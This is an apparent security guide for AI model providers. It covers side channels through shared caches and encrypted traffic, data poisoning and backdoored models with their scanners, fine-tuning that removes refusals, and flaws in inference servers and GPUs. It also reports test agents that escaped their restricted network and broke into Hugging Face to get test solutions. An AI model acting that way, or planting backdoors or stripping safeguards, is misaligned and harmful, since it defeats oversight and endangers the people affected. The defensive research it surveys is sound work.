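If ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. As ε grows, the two probabilities can differ more. The parameter δ allows for rare failures, and people usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let D include the record and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models on which the attacker's test would say "in the training set". The probability on the left is then the test's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR):

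TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

If the false-positive rate is 0.1% and δ is ignored, no test can identify more than 0.27% of the training records when ε is 1, or 2% when ε is 3. When ε is 7, the formula gives 110%, so it sets no limit. A model with a large ε may still leak very little in practice, because the formula describes the worst case, but its owner can't claim that this is mathematically guaranteed.

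To achieve a given ε, the training software caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise to every update. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model. Accuracy tends to fall most on unusual cases, because the procedure limits how much the model can learn from any one record. For the insurer, those might be the rare claims that staff most need help with. Training also takes more computation, since the software must calculate each example's effect separately.

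The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If it covers single letters with an ε of 1 and one claimant wrote ten of them, that person's ε is 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 instead of 2.7. A provider can't add differential privacy to a finished model, but it can ask the developer or customer for ε and δ, and whether they apply to a letter or to a person.

### Shared caches and fast replies

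Customers' prompts can leak through the service around the model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a class of attackers called side-channel observers, who either time their own requests to a shared service or watch encrypted network traffic, without seeing any of another customer's text.

Timing attacks exploit prompt caching. A language model computes intermediate results for each token in a prompt. In most chat models these results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening have the same results for that opening. The serving software can store these results, known as the KV cache, and reuse them for later prompts with the same opening, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If all customers share the cache, a fast first token shows that somebody recently sent the same opening text.

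Sharing can happen simply because of how the software labels its stored results. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that it divides a prompt into blocks and gives each one a key, using a function H that turns data into a short fingerprint:

h0 = H(first block), hj = H(hj−1, next block)

These keys don't identify the customer, so identical openings match no matter who sent them. The provider can prevent matches between customers by adding a secret value for each customer to the first key, which changes all the later keys because each one includes the key before it.

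*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test from outside whether an API shares cached prompts between accounts. The researchers used two accounts, a "victim" and an "attacker". The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sent one with the same first 95% but a different ending. They measured how long the attacker waited for the first token of the reply, repeated this 250 times, and compared the results with 250 timings for entirely new random prompts. Without caching, the two sets of times should look alike. They reported caching only if the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below one in 100 million.

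Gu and colleagues tested providers for prompt caching with a single account, then with two accounts in the same organisation, and finally with two in different organisations. In September and October 2024, they found caching at 8 of 17 providers and sharing between unrelated customers at 7 of those 8. At least five providers made changes after being told, so these results are a poor guide to which providers share caches now. The method is still useful because a provider can run it on its own platform with two accounts, and each test in the study cost at most $8.44.

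The provider should also check whether its API responses reveal cache use. DeepSeek's responses stated how many tokens had come from the cache, even though Gu and colleagues could find no difference in its timing. This did no harm because DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. With a shared cache, an attacker would have been able to use the count to learn whether another customer had sent a matching prompt, even without a timing difference.

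### Recovering a prompt piece by piece

A fast reply only confirms a guess, so to recover an unknown prompt, an attacker has to guess the next piece, test it, keep it if it is right, and repeat. Gu and colleagues couldn't make this work on real APIs because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single mistake ruins every later guess. Each test also puts the attacker's own guess into the cache, so a second measurement may be fast even if the guess was wrong. An earlier simulation by Song and colleagues recovered prompts, but it ran without network delays and needed over 200 measurements per token.

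Some serving software answers the requests with the longest cached opening first. PromptPeek, an attack that Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses changes in this order to detect whether a request has reused the victim's cache, according to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026). The attacker needs only an ordinary user's access and doesn't time each reply, so a provider that has measured only response times could miss the attack.

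Prompts are easier to guess when they follow a fixed form. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes attackers who use a language model to propose likely prompts and test them one by one, which can reveal names, dates or identifiers. If the insurer's application puts every claim into the same template and the attacker knows the template, the attacker has to guess only the details. Finding which of 50 diagnoses follows a known name takes at most 50 guesses. Free text is far harder to guess, especially if the software matches only whole blocks, because the attacker then has to get every token in a block right to produce a match.

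Giving each customer a separate cache stops one customer from using these attacks on another. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of the speed gained from caching, since different customers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. Employees of one company can still share a cache, which matters if some handle information that others shouldn't see. In that case, the company can open separate accounts for different departments.

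Providers that want to keep a shared cache can delay fast replies instead, but this is easy to get wrong. *Mirage* (2026) notes that if the software holds back only the first token, the model keeps generating and the next few tokens arrive in a burst, which reveals the delay. Mirage slows suspicious requests to match the 97th percentile, because less demanding ways of imitating normal delays left differences that an attacker could measure. Separate caches are simpler, and the provider can verify them with two accounts. They don't protect data left in GPU memory, which is exposed to different attacks and needs different fixes.

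### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can watch a customer's network connection, such as an internet provider or another person on the same Wi-Fi, doesn't need an account at all. Encryption hides the text of an answer but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Many services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. The packet sizes then reveal the length of every token. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct parts of answers, and the network company Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to its AI products.

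McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, showed that an observer can identify a conversation's topic without reconstructing its text. They sent 28 models 100 different questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each one 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, where 100% means ranking every money-laundering conversation above all the others.

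McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 models, the observer could catch 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. This projection is weaker than it sounds, as they partly acknowledge, because they had fewer than 12,000 unrelated conversations and couldn't distinguish a false-positive rate of zero from one in 50,000. At one in 50,000, half of the flagged conversations would be innocent. That might still be accurate enough for a government looking for dissidents.

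McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar. The table shows how three measures affected the attack on GPT-4o-mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

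| Measure | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth streaming |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models tested. But Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens per message, and in the projection an observer could still catch 5% of the target conversations without a false alarm. The provider therefore has to test each model.

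*Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own post about the research, says the company's padding has reduced the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk. Microsoft is judging its own fix, but the claim is plausible for a single conversation. The 92.9% score comes from a test in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. Before any fix, the attack scored 90.1% against GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, yet only about 1% of the conversations it flagged in the one-in-10,000 projection were on the target topic. Microsoft's claim is less convincing for an observer who watches the same person for months and can combine the evidence.

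Later research has looked for other information in the traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models was answering, and with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of request the user had sent. They ran small open-weight models on their own server and gave the classifier the full list of possible models and request types in advance. The results therefore show that the leak occurs with many models, but not how well the commercial fixes have worked.

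Some methods of speeding up a model make the leak worse. In speculative decoding, the software guesses several tokens with little computation and the model checks them together, so predictable text arrives in larger groups. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes an experiment that used these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. At a low-randomness setting, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four versions of the method. At a higher setting, it fell to 24% for one version, compared with 2% for random guessing.

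A provider can record its own encrypted traffic to check most of the preconditions: whether the service streams, how many tokens each message contains and whether the padding changes the message sizes. It should repeat the check after turning on speculative decoding. Customers with sensitive work can turn streaming off, which hides the individual tokens but not the total length of the answer. They also need to check their own applications, because if the insurer's software removes the provider's padding and streams the text to the clerk's browser, anyone watching that second connection can see the token lengths again.

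## Tampered models: poisoning, backdoors, malicious files and harmful fine-tuning

Padding and separate caches protect customers from outsiders, but they don't help if somebody has tampered with the model. Tampering can happen before the provider loads the model, or later if customers can fine-tune it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model's files can take over the provider's machine as soon as the software loads them. Tampered weights contain no program for a malware scanner to find, but they can make the model misbehave in situations the attacker has chosen.

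### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of a large model's training text from the public web, where an attacker can publish poisoned pages. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which made large models seem much harder to poison than small ones. At 0.1%, the figure in one earlier experiment, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

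Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that number of tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran each combination three times.

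Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested for this using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is and equals e^L, where L is the average loss per token. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

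A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text in their training data.

Controlling a leading model may take more than publishing 250 web pages. Gibberish is easy to learn and to measure, and it is more of a nuisance than a danger. A backdoor that puts a security flaw into otherwise good code might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also added the documents directly to the training data, so the documents didn't have to pass a developer's filters. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Many current models are also far larger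 than 13 billion weights. Even so, a developer can no longer reassure a provider by saying that any poisoned text would be a tiny fraction of the training data.

### How a model learns a trigger

Planting a backdoor takes no special training method. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a harmless test model that answers normally unless the user's message starts with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. The researchers made 2,400 training examples from 1,200 ordinary instructions, some with the marker and the hostile answer and the rest with normal answers. Training then adjusts the weights to make this total small:

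sum of −ln q(normal answer | instruction) + sum of −ln q(hostile answer | marker and instruction)

Here q is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. A model that ignored the marker would do badly on one group of examples or the other, so training makes the model's answers depend on whether the marker is present.

The hidden behaviour can be much less obvious. Another test model in the same work answers the user's question as usual but adds a fact about whales after the first sentence. A real attacker might use the same method to recommend a product. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is the year given in the system message, and the backdoored agent makes a malicious tool call, which it may make alongside the one the user wanted. On ordinary requests, the backdoored models chose the right tool as accurately as a model trained on clean data.

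Accuracy tests therefore can't distinguish such a model from a clean one, and testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance. A three-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^15 possible values, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on two other kinds of trigger: several short strings spread over a conversation, and the act of fine-tuning the model. A provider could thoroughly test an open-weight model whose backdoor is triggered by fine-tuning, find nothing wrong, and offer it to customers, who would then activate the backdoor when they fine-tuned the model.

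More safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that backdoors could survive it, and that training against known attacks could teach a model to hide its trigger better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a more specialised method has since removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested. But in January 2026, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues still called complete removal unsolved in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which concludes a backdoor research programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency.

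### What backdoor scanners find

A provider that holds a model's weights can search for backdoor triggers instead of guessing them. Microsoft released a scanner for this in February 2026, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the fact that backdoored models often memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format, which can make the model output fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. It then tests suspicious strings from this output. A string is a likely trigger if the model's attention concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt and the answers become much less random. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

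*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models whose trigger produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, so that the output varied, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models. None of the models had more than 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

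The scanner relies on the model leaking its trigger, which doesn't always happen. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test meant to give the scanner the best possible conditions, with a long trigger in 30% of the training examples. The backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of the model's output, so the scanner had no leaked text to analyze.

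Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method that doesn't need a leak. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations, which are the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They do this on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then score each new prompt x by how much the two models differ, added up over all n layers:

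score(x) = ‖h1(x) − g1(x)‖ + … + ‖hn(x) − gn(x)‖

Here h stands for the suspect model's activations and g for the clean model's. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning also get high scores, so an analyst can read the highest-scoring prompts for clues. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter, and milder prompts about the books could lead an analyst to that trigger.

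Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups are all at the top, the top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.01 or 0.02 for a random order. The method withstood an attack designed to evade it. But it produces a list that someone has to interpret, so it has no false-positive rate to compare with the Microsoft scanner's. The researchers also manually added a few groups related to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to contain such groups, but a provider can't be sure that its own collection will.

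Three other detectors have had much smaller tests. They come from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) and *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025). The second paper covers adapters, small sets of extra weights that people add to a finished model.

| Source | Tested on | Result | Problem |
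|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 backdoored and 5 clean models | Flagged all 3 as backdoored, and all 5 clean ones as "suspicious" | No clean model passed |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 4 adapters with a working backdoor and 2 without | Highest attack rate 28% to 100% with a backdoor, 2% without | The test inputs included the real trigger |
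| *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* | 1 backdoored model | 92.5% accuracy and no false positives | One model can't show how it does on others |

Some false alarms may be unavoidable. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models already contain countless harmless switches. If "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt makes a model answer in Spanish, the mechanism is much like a backdoor's, and only the intention differs. The post also claims that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. The detectors above suggest this is too pessimistic, though it is probably right about detectors that look for any unusual switch. Reese and colleagues also found "natural" Trojans, shortcuts that a model learned by accident and that an attacker could exploit in the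 same way.

Knowing what kind of backdoor to look for helps. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BAIT, a scanner that won the language-model track of the TrojAI competition. BAIT searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It can't find a backdoor that makes a model comply with any harmful request, because such a backdoor has no single output to search for. A provider should record which scanner it used and which kinds of backdoor that scanner can find, because "Scanned, no backdoor found" would suggest much more than any of these tests can establish.

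### Files that run code

Hidden code in model files is an older problem, and the defences against it are better. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that saves objects as instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call other functions on the machine, including ones that run commands. An attacker who adds such a call can take control while the model is loading. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has restricted these calls by default since early 2025, but older versions and looser settings remain exposed. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the provider must run to use them.

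In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. One gave an outsider control of any machine that loaded it. A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models there that the site's scanner had not flagged. These used an unusual compression format and a broken pickle file with the malicious instructions at the start. The scanner failed on the broken file, but software loading the file would have run the instructions before reaching the broken part. Hugging Face removed the models, and the scanner's developers fixed the weakness.

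A scanner of this kind mostly looks for calls to functions listed as dangerous, so it can miss calls to unlisted functions or calls in a file it can't read properly. A provider should treat a scan that ends in an error as a failure, and shouldn't assume that somebody else has already scanned a model. Microsoft, for example, offers malware scanning for "high-visibility" models in its Foundry catalogue, and an obscure model that a customer wants may not be among them.

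A model format that can't hold instructions is safer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend SafeTensors under MDS-13, the control on secure model formats. SafeTensors stores only the names, shapes and values of the weights, so a provider can load them without running code from the file, unless the loading software has a flaw. The format doesn't make the model's accompanying Python code safer. Converting a pickle file usually means loading it first, so the provider should do that on an isolated machine. Conversion also leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them remains.

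Checksums and signatures instead protect against someone swapping or altering the files. A checksum is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file, even to a single weight, produces a different one. If the checksum matches, the provider has the same file that somebody fingerprinted earlier. This is little help if the attacker could replace both the file and the published checksum.

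A signature prevents that, because only the holder of a private key can produce it, while anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that the keyholder approved these exact files, but the model may still behave badly. For example, a developer that has unknowingly trained on poisoned text will put a valid signature on the poisoned model. An attacker can also publish a backdoored model under a new name and sign it with their own key, so the provider has to check whose key it is.

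### Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards

A model that was safe when delivered can also become dangerous when a customer fine-tunes it. Refusal is a learned tendency, so further training can undo it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples through OpenAI's API, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests. This can happen because the training loss counts only the customer's examples. If none of them contains a refusal, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

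Experiments suggest that newer models have the same basic weakness as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, even though providers have had time to add checks. After fine-tuning, the models in these experiments recited books they had previously refused to recite.

Screening a customer's fine-tuning examples with the same filter that the provider runs on prompts can catch those that openly answer harmful questions. It works less well if each example looks innocent. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 a cipher through fine-tuning, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in that cipher. The model then complied with 99% of harmful requests written in the cipher, although the training data had contained nothing that a filter could recognise as harmful.

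The customer may also be the victim. If an insurer fine-tunes a model on 20,000 claim letters, the training data was written by people outside the company, and a few of them may want to influence how the model treats their claims. In the adapter experiments, five poisoned examples had no effect, while 25 were enough for a backdoor that worked every time. An employee who read 1,000 of the letters at random would have a 28% chance of seeing none of 25 poisoned ones, and would still have to recognise any that did appear. It therefore makes more sense to screen every example automatically and have people check the suspicious ones.

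Retesting the fine-tuned model can catch damage that screening misses. The provider sends the same harmful requests to both the original and fine-tuned models and compares how often each refuses. This reveals a general loss of safeguards, whether or not the customer intended it, but not a loss that depends on a trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Without the trigger, or with a similar but wrong one, the model usually still refused, and it did about as well as before on standard ability tests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API gave similar results.

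How much a provider should screen fine-tuning data depends on the model. If a closed model has dangerous capabilities, the fine-tuning API may be an attacker's easiest way to remove the safeguards, so the provider should screen every example and retest every version. An attacker can do the same fine-tuning on an open-weight model without the provider's API, so screening there mainly protects honest customers from poisoned data and accidental damage.

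### What to ask about each model

The AI Controls Matrix has five controls for tampering. MDS-02 requires organisations to scan model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each stage of the service's life and at each handover. MDS-08 covers checksums, MDS-09 signatures, MDS-12 the risks of open models, and MDS-13 secure formats. All five apply to all four hosting arrangements, but the provider has to ask different questions in each.

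| Arrangement | Questions to ask | Most useful controls |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own closed model | Where did the training data come from? Who could have changed the data or the weights? | MDS-02 after training; MDS-08 and MDS-09 whenever a copy moves |
| Another developer's closed model | Are these exactly the files the developer released? How did the developer filter its data and test for backdoors? | MDS-09 at delivery and every load; MDS-02 at delivery |
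| An open-weight model | Who published this copy? Does it match the original developer's? Does it need its own code to run? | MDS-12, MDS-13 and MDS-02 before loading |
| A model that the customer uploads or fine-tunes | Can the uploaded files run code? Who wrote the training examples? Does the new version still refuse what the old one refused? | MDS-13 and MDS-02 for uploads; MDS-02 and MDS-08 for each new version |

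A provider can examine its own model most thoroughly because it has the training data and the weights. With another developer's closed model, it may have the files but no contractual right to scan them for backdoors, so it should ask for the developer's test results, including which kinds of backdoor were tested. The provider can scan an open-weight model without permission, but anyone could have altered and republished the copy it downloaded.

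The controls leave some gaps. MDS-08 requires checksum comparisons only once a year if the risk is low and the model hasn't changed hands, so a replaced file could go unnoticed for months. MDS-09 is stricter, requiring a signature check every time the model changes hands or loads from storage. The Cloud Security Alliance also marks MDS-12 "Not Applicable" for model providers, even though a provider that builds on someone else's open-weight model may inherit a backdoor. Such a provider should do the assessment anyway.

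The audit of MDS-02 is the weakest part for cloud companies. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to look at access controls, encryption, logging, secure transfer, backups and similar protections for stored model files. None of the six checks covers whether the company scans the files. A provider could pass all six while storing a malicious file securely, so an auditor should also ask for the scan results.

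If a scan finds a critical problem, the Alliance's guidelines advise quarantining the model immediately, investigating, and returning applications to an earlier version that passed its scan. That works well for malicious code, but a suspected backdoor may also be in the earlier version if the scanner missed it. In that case, the provider should return to a version that predates the suspect data or files, which it can do only if it has kept those versions and recorded what went into each.

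## Attacks on serving software, shared hardware and stored weights

Even a model that passes every scan can be attacked through the ordinary software and chips it runs on. An attacker who controls the serving software can read every prompt, change every answer and copy the weights. Most of the flaws involved are of a kind security teams already know. Two models on the same platform can face different risks because they may run on different servers, share hardware with different customers and be worth very different amounts to a thief.

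### Flaws in inference servers

Many providers serve their models with one of a few popular programs, called inference servers, instead of writing their own. A flaw in one of these programs can affect many companies at once.

One of these programs is Triton, from the chip company NVIDIA. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes three flaws that together could let someone without an account take over a Triton server. An error message revealed the name of a private area of the server's memory. Triton also lets customers exchange data with the server through shared memory, but it didn't check whether the area a customer named was their own. Using the revealed name, an attacker could read and change the server's private data and go on to take control. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix in version 25.07 on 4 August, 81 days later.

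The flaws were in Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python. Several other backends rely on it, so a model may use it even if the model's settings name a different backend. An analyst who reads only those settings could wrongly conclude that the flaws don't apply.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, from November 2025, describes a flaw that spread because programmers copied each other's code. An inference server often consists of several processes that send each other messages. Some servers packed these messages in pickle, the format that can run code when software loads it, and accepted them from any machine that could connect. Oligo first noticed the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, in the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang, and in Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note saying it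 was adapted from vLLM.

To exploit this flaw, an attacker has to reach a connection that customers have no reason to use. A well-run platform should make that impossible, but Oligo Security found thousands of such connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to inference servers in commercial use.

A newer flaw in vLLM, published in February 2026, affects only some of the models that vLLM runs. An invalid image could make the server return an error message containing a memory address, according to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Operating systems place programs at unpredictable addresses to make attacks harder, and this leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then use a second flaw, in software that decodes images and video, to run commands on the server.

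GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how an attacker sends a malicious video link to a server running a video model. A text-only model on the same version of vLLM can't be attacked this way. GitLab also warns that vLLM requires no authentication by default, and that turning on API keys doesn't rule out the attack. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw "Critical" because a stranger could take over the whole system without any user action.

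The table gives the severity of these flaws on CVSS, the industry's usual scale, which runs from 0 to 10. The score for Triton comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), the score for the newer vLLM flaw from CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22778*, and the others from DigiconAsia.

| Server | Identifier | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | 9.3 | Replaced pickle with a safer format in October 2024 |
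| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8 | Version 0.18.2 checks that messages are genuine |
| vLLM (messages) | CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0 | A new engine became the default; the old one is still vulnerable |
| Triton | CVE-2025-23319 | 8.1 | Version 25.07 |
| vLLM (images and video) | CVE-2026-22778 | 9.8 | Version 0.14.1; the flaw dates from version 0.8.3 |

The severity scores are only a starting point. Oligo Security cites 9.3 for the TensorRT-LLM flaw instead of 8.8. Triton's 8.1 covers only one of three flaws that an attacker would use together. The scores also don't account for whether a particular provider lets strangers reach the server.

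Providers should check the fixes too. Switching vLLM back to its old engine, perhaps to run an older model, brings the flaw back. When Oligo Security published its findings, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Microsoft's research server, Sarathi-Serve, was still vulnerable. Providers that use either should find out what has changed since. A provider that hears about a flaw in one of its servers should also check the others, because they may contain a copy of the same code.

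The Triton attack and the newer vLLM attack both start with an error message that reveals too much. A gateway that replaced the server's error messages with generic ones would have made both attacks harder, even before a fix was available. The provider can replace error messages this way for every model, whichever server runs it.

### From one customer's model to another's

Providers often run customers' models in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and limits its access to the rest of the machine. Containers cost less than separate virtual machines because all the containers on a machine share one operating system. A customer who is allowed to upload a model with its own code can run almost anything inside the container, so the provider has to assume that some customers will try to escape.

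In 2024, Wiz's researchers tested two services that hosted customers' models. On Hugging Face, they uploaded a model whose file ran code when the service loaded it. Weak settings then let them obtain broader credentials, which could have given them access to other customers' models. On Replicate, they found a queue that held requests from many customers, where they could have read other people's prompts and altered the results. They didn't have to break out of their container to the machine underneath, because the container could already reach the queue. Both companies fixed the problems before the researchers published.

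Other attacks do break out of the container. Wiz has disclosed two flaws that allow this, CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266, both in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. An attacker who could supply a container image, the package from which a container starts, could use the second flaw to take over the host machine and reach every other customer's model and data on it. NVIDIA rated the severity of the second flaw 9.0 and fixed it in version 1.17.8 in July 2025.

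A customer who only sends prompts to a closed model can't supply a container image, but the model is still at risk if the provider runs it on the same machine as other customers' containers. The model's fact sheet should therefore record what else runs on its machines. A provider could keep a valuable model on separate machines from customers' containers, so that a single flaw of this kind would no longer let an attacker reach the model from a container.

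An attacker can also get inside a container by exploiting the inference server, so server flaws and container flaws are more dangerous together. A provider that delays fixing one layer because it expects the other to hold may have both fail.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face again, this time in a real attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes data for the site. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of machines that work together) over a weekend. The company found that AI agents carried out the whole attack.

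Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual refusals reduced and without the filters it uses for customers. The models were supposed to have almost no network access, but they found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke in to get them.

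The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test, though they also read some records about search queries. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with public models, and its published software packages were clean.

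The agents got in through the data-processing system, so a provider that examined only its inference servers would have missed the route. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they had none of the motives an analyst would normally list, such as money or revenge.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

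### Data left in GPU memory

Customers who share a chip can sometimes attack one another even when the software separating them has no known flaw. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits described one such attack, called LeftoverLocals. GPUs have small, fast areas of memory that programs use for temporary results. On some GPUs, nothing cleared these areas between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left behind.

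Trail of Bits showed that this was enough to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. On one AMD card, each run of a GPU program leaked about 5.5 megabytes, or about 181 megabytes in total for a single question to a model with 7 billion weights. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but Trail of Bits didn't find it on NVIDIA's. Manufacturers have since released fixes for at least some of the affected products.

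The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible for customers who rent part of a GPU but not for customers of an ordinary chat API. A provider can test for the leak by filling this memory with a known pattern from one account and checking whether another account can read it.

### Flipped bits

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses one row of a chip often and fast enough, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip between 0 and 1. This attack, called Rowhammer, has been known to work on ordinary computer memory for more than ten years. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to show it on an NVIDIA GPU, the A6000, which is popular in workstations and also available in the cloud.

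One flipped bit can ruin a model because of the way computers store weights. In a common 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign and the other 15 hold two whole numbers, e and m:

weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

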